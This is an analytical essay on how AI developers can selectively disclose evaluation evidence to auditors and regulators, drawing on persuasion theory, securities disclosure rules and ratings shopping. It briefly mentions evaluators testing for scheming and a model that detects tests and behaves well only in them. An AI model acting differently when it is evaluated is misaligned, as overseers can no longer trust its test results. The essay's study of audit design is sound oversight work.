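B loses 0.15 from the signal under the first rule but gains 0.20 from it under the second. Current law is closer to the second, so even selective evidence given to one regulator is more likely to help the others than to harm them. The bigger danger is that a developer will disclose nothing. It would then get all 1,000 models released, compared with 600 if it sent the signal, so a developer that cared only about releases would not volunteer the evidence. Legal duties to disclose therefore matter more under the second rule. If governments began to require approval before release, the first row of the table would apply, and the harm described earlier would become possible.

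To lower the payoffs of three auditors when two must approve, the developer has to show "approve" to exactly two of them for many unsafe models. The messages to embedded assessors are also structured differently from this, because the assessors run many of their own tests and the developer does not choose each result. Their assignments mostly follow their expertise, with SecureBio specialising in biological risks, Goodfire in the internal workings of models and Apollo in scheming. Some subjects overlap. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's training, so each has some chance of noticing what the other missed.

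Dividing evidence among auditors by expertise can help them, as it helped Bardhi and Guo's voters. But it can also make them lose the gain from a shared report, as in the six-property example of Yachbes and Tardos, though the auditors there were still no worse off than with no disclosure.

The arrangements leave developers some freedom to choose evidence based on what they already know. For example, a developer that knows of a weakness could refuse the access that would expose it. Security, cost and the small number of qualified evaluators can also explain a limited scope, so a limited scope is not evidence that a developer has done this. Whatever the reason for a refusal, Transluce's right to publish it is useful because it lets readers see what the evidence does not cover.

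Auditors can sometimes work from the same evidence. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three published joint tests of AI systems by government institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running the models. A joint report gives all the participants the same results, which prevents a developer from telling them different things. However, institutes that did not run the tests still depend on those that did, and may be unable to repeat the tests themselves.

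Knowledge of the signal, meaning how the developer selected the evidence, has improved most. The lone auditor's guarantee requires this knowledge, and the confidential contract terms of 2025 made it hard for anyone outside the agreement to get. Transluce and Apollo can now describe their access publicly, and METR can say whether redactions affected its conclusions. But redactions in the Frontier Risk Report could go unmarked if METR did not judge them important enough, so a reader with different concerns might not know that something relevant was missing.

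### Has any auditor ended up worse off?

In the closest cases, auditors or readers lacked information that would have helped them. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had been unable to check the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had changed the safeguards to fix a problem, and said its own external testing confirmed that the final version blocked every verified way of getting seriously dangerous help with hacking. The institute would have been better off testing the final version, but it knew what its tests had not covered and could allow for that, so nothing suggests it was worse off than with no access.

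Readers of Anthropic's August report similarly had a vaguer account of the company's research speed than METR did, and learned of the difference in November. METR saw both versions, so the redactions did not affect its verdict. Other auditors and regulators who relied on the public version had less precise information, but there is no evidence that they made worse decisions than they would have with no report.

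An auditor can also lose in ways that the running example leaves out. Few organisations can carry out embedded assessments, and Charnock and colleagues expect that some will have to move staff from other testing and research. An evaluator that softens a claim to preserve its access may damage its reputation even if its overall verdict is right. These losses could in principle outweigh the value of what it learns, although the evaluators involved have chosen to continue. METR described its work with the four developers as an excellent step forward, and Transluce plans to expand its embedded work.

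People who hear only that a review took place are the most likely to be misled. Charnock and colleagues warn that such people may treat a developer's participation as proof that its practices are sound. In the running example, a regulator that approved every reviewed model for this reason would be right 30% of the time, compared with 70% if it had never heard of the review. There is no record of a regulator making that mistake.

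## How does AI disclosure differ from disclosure to investors and buyers?

When a company tells some investors more than others, the favoured investors usually gain at the others' expense. Auditors don't profit from one another's ignorance in this way, but they can all end up worse off, as the members of an approval panel did. Economists have studied selective disclosure in markets for shares, credit ratings and jobs for decades, and some of their findings also apply to AI.

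### Costly acts and designed evidence

Persuasion is different from market signalling, which Michael Spence described in 1973. In Spence's model, workers know how productive they are but employers don't, and education costs productive workers less than it costs others. Productive workers can therefore show employers that they are productive by getting a degree that the others would not find worthwhile, even if it teaches them nothing useful. Spence called the degree a signal, but "costly act" is clearer here because "signal" means something else in persuasion theory.

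Suppose an AI developer already knows whether its model is safe. It can offer a large reward to anyone who finds a dangerous fault, and the auditor must decide whether to approve the model before anyone can claim the reward. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, and the offer costs it 0.2 on average if the model is safe and 1.2 if it is unsafe, so only developers with safe models will make the offer. The auditor can then approve models that come with the offer, reject the rest and always be right.

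If making the offer lowers the payoff of an unsafe model's developer by only 0.8, the offer no longer completely separates safe models from unsafe ones. In equilibrium, developers make the offer for every safe model and for 3/7 of unsafe ones, and the auditor approves 80% of the models that come with an offer. The auditor is then right 70% of the time, the same as under the developer's best signal.

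Market signalling can leave the senders worse off. In Spence's original example, an unproductive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a productive one is worth 2. Productive workers can set themselves apart with a degree that costs them 0.5, which leaves them with 1.5. If nobody could get a degree, everyone would earn the average, which is more than 1.5 when most workers are productive. In that case, the degree leaves both kinds of worker worse off, while competing employers break even with or without it.

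AI disclosure has elements of both theories. A developer designs evidence, as in persuasion, when it chooses which tests to run, which versions of a model auditors can examine and how much detail to report. Inviting auditors into its offices is closer to a costly act, but that reveals something only if it costs more for a developer with something to hide, and desks and staff time cost every developer about the same. Giving auditors the right to publish unfavourable conclusions is more revealing, because a developer has more to lose from it if they are likely to find problems.

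### How selective disclosure harms investors

Suppose a share will be worth either $60 or $40, with equal probability, and people trade it at $50. The company privately tells one fund which it will be. The fund buys on good news and sells on bad news, gaining $10 per share either way, and whoever trades with it loses the same amount. If the company told everyone at once, the price would move immediately and nobody could profit from the news.

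People who never trade with the fund also lose money. Suppose one in five traders has heard the news, the others buy or sell at random, and all of them trade through a dealer. When the dealer receives an order to buy, the probability of good news rises from 0.5 to 0.6. To break even, the dealer must sell the share at $52 and buy it at $48. In every five trades, the informed trader gains $8 and the other four lose an average of $2 each.

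These gains and losses cancel, so the tip can make every trader worse off only if it stops people from making trades that would have benefited both sides, as happened to Hirshleifer's farmers when a forecast ended their chance to share risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) raised a similar concern in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), arguing that selective disclosure makes investors lose confidence in the fairness of markets.

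The SEC also worried that companies could reward friendly analysts with private information. Analysts, who study companies and advise investors, might then slant their reports to keep their access. The SEC cited accounts of companies excluding critical analysts from calls and meetings.

### The US rule against selective disclosure

The SEC responded with Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), which took effect in October 2000. If a company intentionally gives important non-public information to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must give the public the same information at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company has until 24 hours after a senior official learns of it or the start of the next day's trading in New York, whichever is later.

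The rule does not apply to disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers and accountants, or to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The SEC also narrowed the rule so that it would not interfere with communications to government agencies. A similar rule for AI would therefore not cover most disclosures to auditors and regulators, because auditors usually sign confidentiality agreements and regulators are government agencies.

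Early evidence suggested that the rule worked. Gintschel and Markov (2004), in *The effectiveness of Regulation FD*, found that analysts' forecasts and recommendations moved share prices 28% less after the rule than before. The size of the drop varied with characteristics of the stock and the analyst's firm that were related to earlier selective disclosure.

But some companies became harder to learn about. Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira compared companies of different sizes from 1997 to 2002, in work summarised in the NBER's *SEC Regulation FD Raises the Cost of Capital for Small Firms*. Small companies lost 17% of the analysts who followed them, while large companies gained 7%. Large companies became almost twice as likely to announce earnings information voluntarily, but small ones did not announce significantly more. Analysts' forecasts for small companies became less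 accurate, and investors demanded higher returns from small companies that had lost analysts. Regulation FD also hurt companies with complex businesses more than others, perhaps because complicated information is easier to explain in private conversation.

Researchers disagree about the rule's average effect on the cost of raising money. *Regulation FD*, a review of the research by Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), concluded that the rule did not appear to reduce the information available about the average company but did reduce it for small and high-technology ones.

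Enforcement of Regulation FD made a large difference to selective disclosure. In 2005, a federal judge rejected the SEC's case against Siebel Systems over what one of its executives had told investors in private meetings. Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025), in *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts*, compared the years before and after the decision. After it, analysts' reports moved share prices by an extra 0.09 percentage points a day, a substantial increase given that the same companies' public announcements moved prices by 0.76%. Foreign companies exempt from the rule showed no significant change. Ali and colleagues found that selective disclosure returned to about its level before Regulation FD and stayed there for roughly four years, until the SEC began enforcing the rule again in 2009.

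This evidence is indirect, because outsiders rarely know what managers tell analysts in private. To look for leaks, Campbell, Twedt and Whipple (2016), in *Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?*, instead studied trading around announcements that companies made to comply with the rule. In the two hours around an announcement, 20% of the unusual trading took place in the hour before it. Company insiders and large traders accounted for about half of that early trading. When the news was bad and important, price movements in the hour before the announcement predicted those in the hour after it.

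Regulation FD restricts selective disclosure, but it allows a manager to give an analyst a minor fact, even if that fact reveals something important when combined with what the analyst already knows. According to Bengtzen (2017), selected investors were still paying billions of dollars for private access to managers. A rule against selective disclosure can therefore reduce the advantage of private access without ending it.

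### Publishing only the best rating

Companies that sell bonds and similar assets usually pay agencies to rate the risk of those assets. In a practice called ratings shopping, a company sees several ratings before choosing which to publish, and this can mislead investors even when every agency is honest.

Skreta and Veldkamp argued in 2009 that ratings shopping becomes more tempting as assets become more complex. For example, suppose an asset deserves a score of 70 and each agency's score is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. The table gives the average published score when the company publishes only the highest score.

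| Number of agencies | Each score is wrong by 2 | Each score is wrong by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70 | 70 |
| Two | 71 | 80 |
| Three | 71.5 | 85 |

A company gains little by shopping for ratings on a simple asset, because the agencies nearly agree. On a complex asset, the agencies' honest mistakes are large, so the company can publish the most flattering rating. Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why ratings became inflated before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, even though companies had been paying for ratings since the 1970s.

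*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds that agencies may understate risk to win business and that some investors take ratings at face value. It finds that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a single agency with the same rating policy, because issuers can shop for favorable ratings.

In the earlier example of secret testing, an auditor that trusted a single pass was right 72% of the time if the developer had run one test, but only 55% of the time if it had run two and could hide one. A regulator that trusts a single pass would also be right only 55% of the time if two honest evaluators ran one test each and the developer could hide one report. The second evaluator produces useful evidence, but it also gives the developer another chance to get a favourable report.

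Bolton and colleagues recommend that companies pay for a rating before the agency proposes one, and that every rating become public. Paying first stops an agency from winning business with a generous rating, and publication stops the company from hiding a bad one. AI evaluators would need payment and access that did not depend on their findings. Shopping for a favorable assessment is probably a greater danger with AI than with simple bonds, because evaluators who examine a complex model in different ways may honestly reach very different conclusions.

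### When receivers bid against one another

A voting panel gives the developer a reason to send private messages. Receivers who compete for what the sender offers often remove that reason.

Asseyer and Ravindran (2025), in *Information Design with Competing Receivers*, study a sender who reveals evidence to several bidders and then accepts at most one offer. Losing bidders end up as well off as if they had never taken part. If the state doesn't affect how the sender values each offer, the sender can always do as well by giving every bidder the same information as by informing them separately.

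In the simplest example, the state is good with probability 1/3. Bidder 1's offer is worth 2 to the sender and bidder 2's is worth 1. In the good state, whichever bidder wins gains 1. In the bad state, bidder 1 would lose 1 by winning and bidder 2 would lose 2. If the sender reveals the state only to bidder 2, bidder 1 never makes an offer, and the sender accepts bidder 2's offer in the good state, for an expected payoff of 1/3. If the sender reveals the state to both, bidder 1 wins in the good state, and the expected payoff doubles to 2/3. The sender can raise it to 4/3 by publicly reporting "good" whenever the state is good and half the time when it is bad, which leaves bidder 1 just willing to bid.

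The general proof starts with any set of private messages and replaces them with a public announcement of the offer that would have won. The winner is still willing to make that offer, because it learns no more from the announcement than it would have learned from winning. Rival bids stop the winner from offering less. If another bidder now wants to make an offer the sender prefers, the sender gains.

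In German offshore wind auctions, a government agency tests the wind and seabed conditions at a site and gives the results to all interested bidders. According to Asseyer and Ravindran, the government could not do better by giving different bidders different results.

The theorem can fail if the sender's preferences depend on the state. In another example from the paper, bidder 1 can make an offer worth 10 to the sender or one worth 1. Bidder 2 can make an offer worth 1, but only if the offer suits the state. Bidder 1 would rather make the low offer, but is willing to make the high one if it doesn't know the state. The sender therefore reveals the state to bidder 2 alone, so that bidder 2 can always make a suitable offer. Bidder 1 then has to make the high offer to win. The sender never accepts bidder 2's offer, but it gets 10, compared with at most 4 from public information.

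Chen and Qi (2024), in *Optimality of Public Persuasion in Job Seeking*, reach a similar result for a school adviser who recommends a student to several employers. The student accepts the best offer. The adviser can do no better than to send every employer the same recommendation, whether or not the employers can talk to one another.

Their numerical example shows why separate messages fail. Student quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Employer 1 hires from a group only if its average quality is at least 0.9, and employer 2 only if the average is at least 0.7. A job with employer 1 is worth 2 to a student, and a job with employer 2 is worth 1. If the adviser treated the employers separately, it would recommend students above 0.8 to employer 1 and students above 0.4 to employer 2. But every student above 0.8 would choose employer 1, leaving employer 2 with those between 0.4 and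 0.8, whose average quality is 0.6. Employer 2 would foresee this and make no offers, so only 20% of students would find jobs and the average student's payoff would be 0.4.

With the best public recommendations, 12.5% of students go to employer 1 and 37.5% to employer 2, and the average payoff is 0.625. Each recommendation names one employer. A less attractive employer has no reason to compete for the student, who would refuse its offer. A more attractive employer could hire the student but would lose by doing so.

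The same reasoning explains why a panel of auditors is different. Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, of which 300 are safe as before, and wants to sell each one to one of three buyers. Each buyer insists that at least half the models it gets are safe. The table compares these buyers with three auditors who vote sincerely.

| | Three buyers, one of whom gets each model | Three auditors, two of whom must approve |
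|---|---|---|
| Receivers that each safe model can reassure | 1 | 3 |
| Wrongful purchases or votes the receivers will accept | 300 | 900 |
| Wrongful purchases or votes needed per unsafe model | 1 | 2 |
| Unsafe models sold or approved | 300 | 450 |

Each auditor counts all 300 safe models as reasons to follow the messages it receives, so the developer can use the same safe models to persuade all three. A buyer, by contrast, benefits only from the safe models it gets. The developer can sell at most 300 unsafe models, whatever messages it sends, and it can reach that limit with a public report.

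This protection depends on buyers considering what winning implies about a model's safety. If they ignored this, the developer could recommend every safe model to all three and divide the 700 unsafe ones among them. Each buyer would expect 300 safe models and about 233 unsafe ones. But the three would share the safe models, so each would get about 100 safe and 233 unsafe, and make a loss. Sincere voters make a similar mistake when they ignore what a decisive vote implies about the model. But a winning buyer always bears the result of its own bid, whereas an auditor can approve a model without risk if its vote won't change the outcome.

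A developer that needs only one auditor, as under the Illinois law, is somewhat like a seller choosing among bids. But an auditor that wins the work by being lenient does not necessarily suffer the consequences of its mistakes, so competition between auditors may lower standards.

### How audits differ from markets

**Auditors do not trade against each other.** An auditor that sees a confidential report cannot use it to take money from another auditor. This removes the main way selective disclosure harms investors, and gives auditors less reason to hide what they know. But auditors' gains and losses do not have to cancel, so selective disclosure could harm all of them at once.

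In a share market, anyone who sees the price move learns something about what informed traders know. Three auditors with different confidential results have no such price to learn from, even though their messages might together show that a model is unsafe. Joint harm is therefore more likely, unless the auditors compare results or publish verdicts that let others work out what they saw.

**Auditors may share an aim.** Investors who learn something valuable usually want to trade before others find out. Auditors who all want the right decision have no such reason for secrecy, although a wrong decision hurts them all. On balance, a shared aim makes joint harm less likely if the auditors can talk, because they then have the motive and the means to prevent it. They get little of this benefit if confidentiality agreements stop them from talking.

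**Errors harm third parties.** An investor who trusts an inflated rating loses their own money. An auditor that approves an unsafe model may lose little, while people who had no part in the decision suffer. Suppose the auditor in the running example gains one point for approving a safe model and loses only half a point for approving an unsafe one. It will approve at a posterior of one third, so the developer can get 300 safe models and 600 unsafe ones approved per thousand. The auditor breaks even. If the public gains one point from each safe approval and loses one from each unsafe approval, it is 300 points worse off than if the auditor had rejected every model.

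An auditor's errors harm other auditors only if they care about the people affected. Regulators in other countries often do, because an unsafe model could reach people they are responsible for. This creates the spillover that reduced both regulators' payoffs from 0.70 to 0.55, so joint harm is more likely than in a market where buyers bear their own losses.

**Some results are dangerous to publish.** Regulation FD can rely on publication because an earnings forecast does not usually help anyone commit a crime, whereas a report on how to get past a model's safeguards might. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep some results private, but outsiders can find it hard to tell when they are using that reason as an excuse. Confidential disclosure makes correlated private messages possible, which raises the risk of joint harm. But publication is not always safer, because an accurate public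 report could harm every regulator at once if attackers used it before the developer fixed the problem.

**The same few developers and auditors meet repeatedly, which can discourage deception.** Suppose a developer uses the correlated signal on a panel of three, raising its approval rate from 60% to 75%. If the auditors find out, they will reject its next nine models. The developer gains 0.15 approvals now and risks losing 5.4 later, so a 3% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. The threat is credible because rejecting everything gives the auditors a payoff of 0.70, the same as they would get from the developer's best public signal. But an auditor cannot discover the correlation from its own record, so the threat works only if the auditors compare records.

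Repeated dealings can also make auditors too lenient. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015) models a rating agency that wants to seem credible to investors and lenient to the companies that pay it. AI evaluators may face the same conflict, because they need the public's trust and the developers' continued cooperation. With so few leading developers, an evaluator that loses access to one has few others to study. Repetition makes joint harm less likely when auditors compare their experience and can manage without access to any one developer, and more likely when each depends on a developer's goodwill.

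## What would a duty to show every auditor the same results gain and cost?

A duty to show every auditor the same results would prevent the harm that private messages do to a voting panel, but the auditors would still see only the evidence that the developer chose to disclose. To do better, they need to see every result or choose the tests themselves. Requiring developers to allow this can discourage testing, spread dangerous information and drive away developers who take part voluntarily.

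### Three duties that people often confuse

The table shows how often the auditors are right under each duty in two of the earlier examples. In one, the developer sends correlated messages to three auditors, two of whom must approve. In the other, it secretly runs six tests and shows one passing result to auditors who believe it ran only one test.

| The developer's duty | Correlated messages | Secret tests |
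|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Show every auditor the same results | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Show every auditor every result | 0.70, or 1.00 if it has already run a perfect evaluation | 0.72 |
| Let the auditors choose the tests | 1.00 if a perfect evaluation exists | 0.997 with six tests |

If the developer must show all three auditors the same results, it uses its best public signal. It loses 150 approvals per thousand models, all for unsafe models, so the duty doesn't keep any safe model off the market. But a developer that tests in secret can comply by showing everyone the same lucky pass.

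The same duty does not help the two regulators who were harmed by each other's mistakes, because a public report had already reduced both their payoffs to 0.55. It can also do harm. Regulator C lost only when A and B both approved the same unsafe model, so C was better off when private messages kept them from doing so.

The benefit of a duty to show every result depends on which tests the developer runs. If the developer has already run a perfect evaluation, perhaps to find faults it wanted to fix, the auditors learn the truth. But a developer that expects the duty and cares only about approval will run only the evaluation that passes 3/7 of unsafe models. In the secret-testing example, it will stop after one test, because a second could only lose it approvals.

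Fixing the number of results a developer must show isn't enough, because the developer can run more tests and pick the best ones. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which informed senders similarly chose which genuine evidence to disclose from a larger pool. The experimental results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

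Letting auditors choose the tests removes the developer's control over how informative the evidence is. This choice doesn't help if nobody has a good test for the danger, or if the model detects every test and behaves well in it.

### Why a developer might test less

The main economic objection to compulsory disclosure is that a developer can avoid reporting a bad result by never looking for it. Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009) studies a biased sender who pays for research and can report the results selectively. When the receiver can't see how much research the sender did, the sender does more and, in equilibrium, discloses everything it finds.

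Secrecy has this effect because it makes the receiver suspicious. A sender that can hide its research is tempted to do extra so that it has more results to choose from, and the receiver expects this. If an auditor expects ten results and sees eight, it assumes that the other two were bad, so the developer has to run and show all ten. If the developer had to report every test, it could run only eight and save the cost of the other two, because the auditor would know that it had hidden nothing. Secrecy makes the sender worse off, but the extra research can benefit society, so compulsory disclosure can reduce welfare.

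This argument holds only if the auditor can work out how much testing the developer did. The auditor who trusted one pass out of six could not. Henry also identifies cases where the sender does withhold evidence, and compulsory disclosure is more attractive in those cases.

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that secrecy can increase testing even when tests cost nothing. A company can test a product until a deadline, when a regulator decides whether to withdraw it. The company is more willing than the regulator to keep a risky product on the market, but both would withdraw one they knew to be unsafe. At any moment, a test may prove the product safe or unsafe. Proof of safety tends to arrive sooner than proof of danger, so a long period of testing without proof of either is weak evidence that the product is unsafe.

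If the regulator can watch the testing, the company may stop just before the lack of proof would lead to a withdrawal. If testing is secret, the company can safely continue to the deadline. It reveals any proof of danger, because it too wants to withdraw an unsafe product, and otherwise says nothing.

A simplified version with invented numbers has a single test. Of 1,000 AI models on the market, 600 are safe. An auditor withdraws any model that is more likely to be unsafe than safe. The test would prove 400 models safe and 100 unsafe, and would be inconclusive for the other 500, of which 200 are safe. For each model that stays on the market, the developer gains 1 point if it is safe and loses 0.25 if it is unsafe.

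If the auditor sees the test results, it withdraws all 500 models with inconclusive results, and the developer gets 400 points. Without the test, every model stays on the market and the developer gets 600 − 100 = 500 points, so a developer that must share the results doesn't test. If the developer can test secretly, it withdraws the 100 models it knows to be unsafe, doesn't disclose the other results and gets 600 − 75 = 525 points. The auditor leaves the remaining 900 models on the market because it knows that 600 of them are safe, and it is right about 700 models instead of the 600 it would be right about without the test.

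The result changes with how much the developer loses from an unsafe model:

| Developer's loss per unsafe model on the market | Auditor is right if it sees the test | Auditor is right if the test is secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1, the same as the auditor | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A developer that loses 0.6 points would run the test even with the auditor watching, so secrecy only lets it hide inconclusive results. A developer that loses nothing has no reason to report danger, so secrecy makes no difference. Secret testing therefore helps the auditor only when the two sides disagree a lot but not completely. Herresthal also finds that, in the main model, the decision maker must already be inclined to keep the product. The running example meets neither condition, because the developer wants approval whatever the truth and the auditor starts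 out inclined to reject.

AI regulation today is closer to the example with 600 safe models. Most regulators can't block a release, and a developer whose model causes a disaster may suffer too. A duty to report every result could therefore discourage some searches for serious faults in released models. The effect is probably smaller for the tests that developers need in order to build and improve their products, because skipping those would be expensive.

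Random inspection can preserve some of the incentive to test. Herresthal proves that, when secrecy helps the decision maker, the decision maker does even better by seeing the full record with some intermediate probability. In the example, a developer that loses 0.25 points per unsafe model will still run the test if the auditor has a 20% chance of seeing the result. The auditor is then right 72% of the time. Another remedy is to add a tester stricter than the regulator, which would keep looking for faults after the developer wanted to stop and so encourage the developer to continue.

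Fines for hiding results have a similar drawback. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a company whose test may be positive, negative or inconclusive. The company wants to hide negative results, but an inspector may catch and fine it. Stricter enforcement reduces both hiding and the company's incentive to test, partly because the public thinks better of a silent company after an inspector has found nothing, so a company can do quite well without any evidence. In one of their examples, the best policy allows some hiding, even if more inspections would cost nothing.

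Tougher enforcement is safer when the information already exists. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who know their own circumstances and may lie about them, such as welfare applicants. In that model, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the auditor. The case for a strict duty is therefore strongest for results a developer already has and for tests the law requires it to run.

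### Dangerous details, withdrawal and specialisation

Sending every result to every auditor gives more people access to dangerous details, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. If each auditor has an independent 2% chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak is 2% with one auditor and 18% with ten.

Auditors can often do without these details. For example, they can learn that attackers defeated a safeguard in 12 of 100 attempts without learning how. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and give enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. But repeating an attack requires the method, so at least one auditor with good security should have it.

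A rigid rule could prevent useful disclosure to even one auditor. Suppose a developer is willing to show a perfectly accurate but dangerous evaluation to one trusted auditor with a veto. The other auditors could follow that auditor's vote, and the panel would always be right. If the developer had to show the evaluation to everyone or no one, it might show no one, and the panel would then be right only 70% of the time.

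Whether a developer would withdraw from auditing depends on what it could release without taking part. If it needs the panel's approval, it would accept even the strictest duty, because it would still get 300 approvals per thousand models with perfect tests and none if it refused to take part. If auditors can stop only models they know are unsafe, it can release every model by refusing, so any duty gives it a reason to withdraw.

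Voluntary auditing is closer to the second case. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that outside evaluations usually happen when a developer agrees to or pays for them. A duty to show every auditor the same results would therefore need to come with some reward to keep developers volunteering. Connecticut's pilot scheme, for example, lets companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases.

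Specialised auditors may have little use for one another's results. A biologist can't do much with the records of a hacking test, and in Bardhi and Guo's model, limiting evidence to each auditor's own subject can protect a panel. But all the auditors should at least know which version of the AI model each of them tested and which tests the developer ran, since that information is easy to share and seldom dangerous.

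### When privacy limits what auditors see

Developers also restrict access to protect people whose information is in the audit data. One method is differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. The privacy budget is the total amount of information that may be released. Giving one statistic a larger share makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others.

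In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study a developer who knows how the auditor will divide this budget and its limited capacity for follow-up investigations. The developer puts more effort into reducing the harms that the auditor can see clearly and less into reducing the others.

The worked example has three kinds of harm, each with an initial size of 1. Society cares three times as much about the first as about either of the others. If the auditor treats all three equally, the developer reduces each to 0.84. If the auditor instead gives the first harm 60% of its follow-up capacity and 80% of the privacy budget, that harm falls to 0.69, while each of the others is 0.95. This lowers total harm, weighted by importance, from 4.19 to 3.97, but people exposed to the other two harms are worse off than under equal treatment.

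In simulations, a method that takes the developer's response into account reduced a measure of poorly observed harm by 5–14% when all harms mattered equally and by 20–44% when some mattered more than others. Burnat and Davidson don't claim that AI auditors already work this way, and they show that a strategic response does not always make matters worse.

A duty to show all auditors the same noisy statistics would give them the same blind spots, which the developer could learn and exploit. Giving each auditor less noisy statistics about a different harm might reduce this problem, but the privacy limit would still apply to all the statistics together, because the auditors could combine them and learn more about individuals.

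### What the current proposals would prevent

Registers of tests are meant to stop developers from hiding failures. Under *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations, evaluators submit their plans to a time-stamped repository before collecting their main data and document later changes. Kalkar and colleagues propose that verifiers record the question, the model version and their methods in advance, then report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. Both proposals cover the evaluator's own tests. To expose a developer's secret tests, a register would also have to include the developer's internal runs, and someone would have to check it against computer records.

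A register could also block Kerman and colleagues' method of producing correlated messages, which mixes a thorough evaluation with a lenient one. The method works only because no auditor knows which evaluation its result came from. If the register described both evaluations and each result was labelled with its evaluation, the two auditors with lenient results would know that only 300 of the 750 models that passed were safe, so both would reject them all. The developer would do better with a public signal, which would bring the panel back to 0.70. A register would not stop a developer that used three evaluations with different weaknesses, each wrongly passing 3/7 of unsafe models. The developer would have to arrange for every unsafe model that passed any of them to pass exactly two, and such evaluations would be hard to find.

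A list of tests is less useful when tests can be inconclusive, because a developer with a bad result can pretend it learned nothing. Dahm and colleagues cite their earlier finding that, for this reason, registers of clinical trials do not by themselves eliminate selective reporting. In their model, a voluntary database of results works better because a company that learned nothing can prove it, which makes silence look suspicious.

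*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* also raises the objection that a public register might commit researchers to publishing dangerous results, and that a missing result could suggest they had found something dangerous. A regulator could avoid much of this risk by keeping the register confidential.

When evaluators control publication, a developer cannot remove unfavourable results before others read them. SecureBio, the biosecurity evaluator, lets developers identify confidential business information in its reports but not remove unfavourable findings. It withholds dangerous biological details itself and states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar limits on developers, with an independent arbitrator to settle disputes over access.

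They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid verdict, so that a developer can't get a favourable report by withholding what the evaluator needs. This works well if a model needs a favourable report before release. A developer that can release the model anyway loses only some credibility from an inconclusive verdict.

If auditors share results under common confidentiality rules, the developer loses the advantage of telling them different things. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, proposes common levels of access and stronger security controls for outside evaluators, in a project supported by Google. Common levels would help decide which auditors could safely exchange results. Kalkar and colleagues would send each verifier's full report to the assessed company and to the body that licenses verifiers, while others received only the parts they needed. The licensing body could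 then notice if a developer had given two verifiers conflicting evidence, but it would have to warn the verifiers or act on the conflict itself.

Auditors also need to keep some information private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' information. If a developer learns the test questions, it can train its model to answer them. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on its other tasks. Auditors can share the results of such tests without sharing the questions.

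**Licensed verification bodies** could make auditors more independent. California's governor signed two AI auditing laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant reaches its conclusions free from the control of the company it assesses. The company may pay the verifier, but the payment must not depend on the result. Applicants must also say which tests and methods they propose to use, which gives verifiers more say over the evidence.

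The second law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from conducting the audits the law covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own rules before national and international standards were ready. Conflicting rules could make it harder for auditors in different places to compare results.

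SB 813 reduces the risk that a verifier will sell a favourable verdict, but it doesn't require a developer to hire a verifier or show several of them the same evidence. An audit that follows the state's standards can count in a developer's favour in court without settling the case, so some developers may volunteer for one. The law doesn't stop a developer from hiring two verifiers and publishing only the better report. In the earlier example of two honest evaluators, this reduced a trusting regulator's accuracy from 72% to 55%. Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they hire and every verdict would prevent this selective publication.
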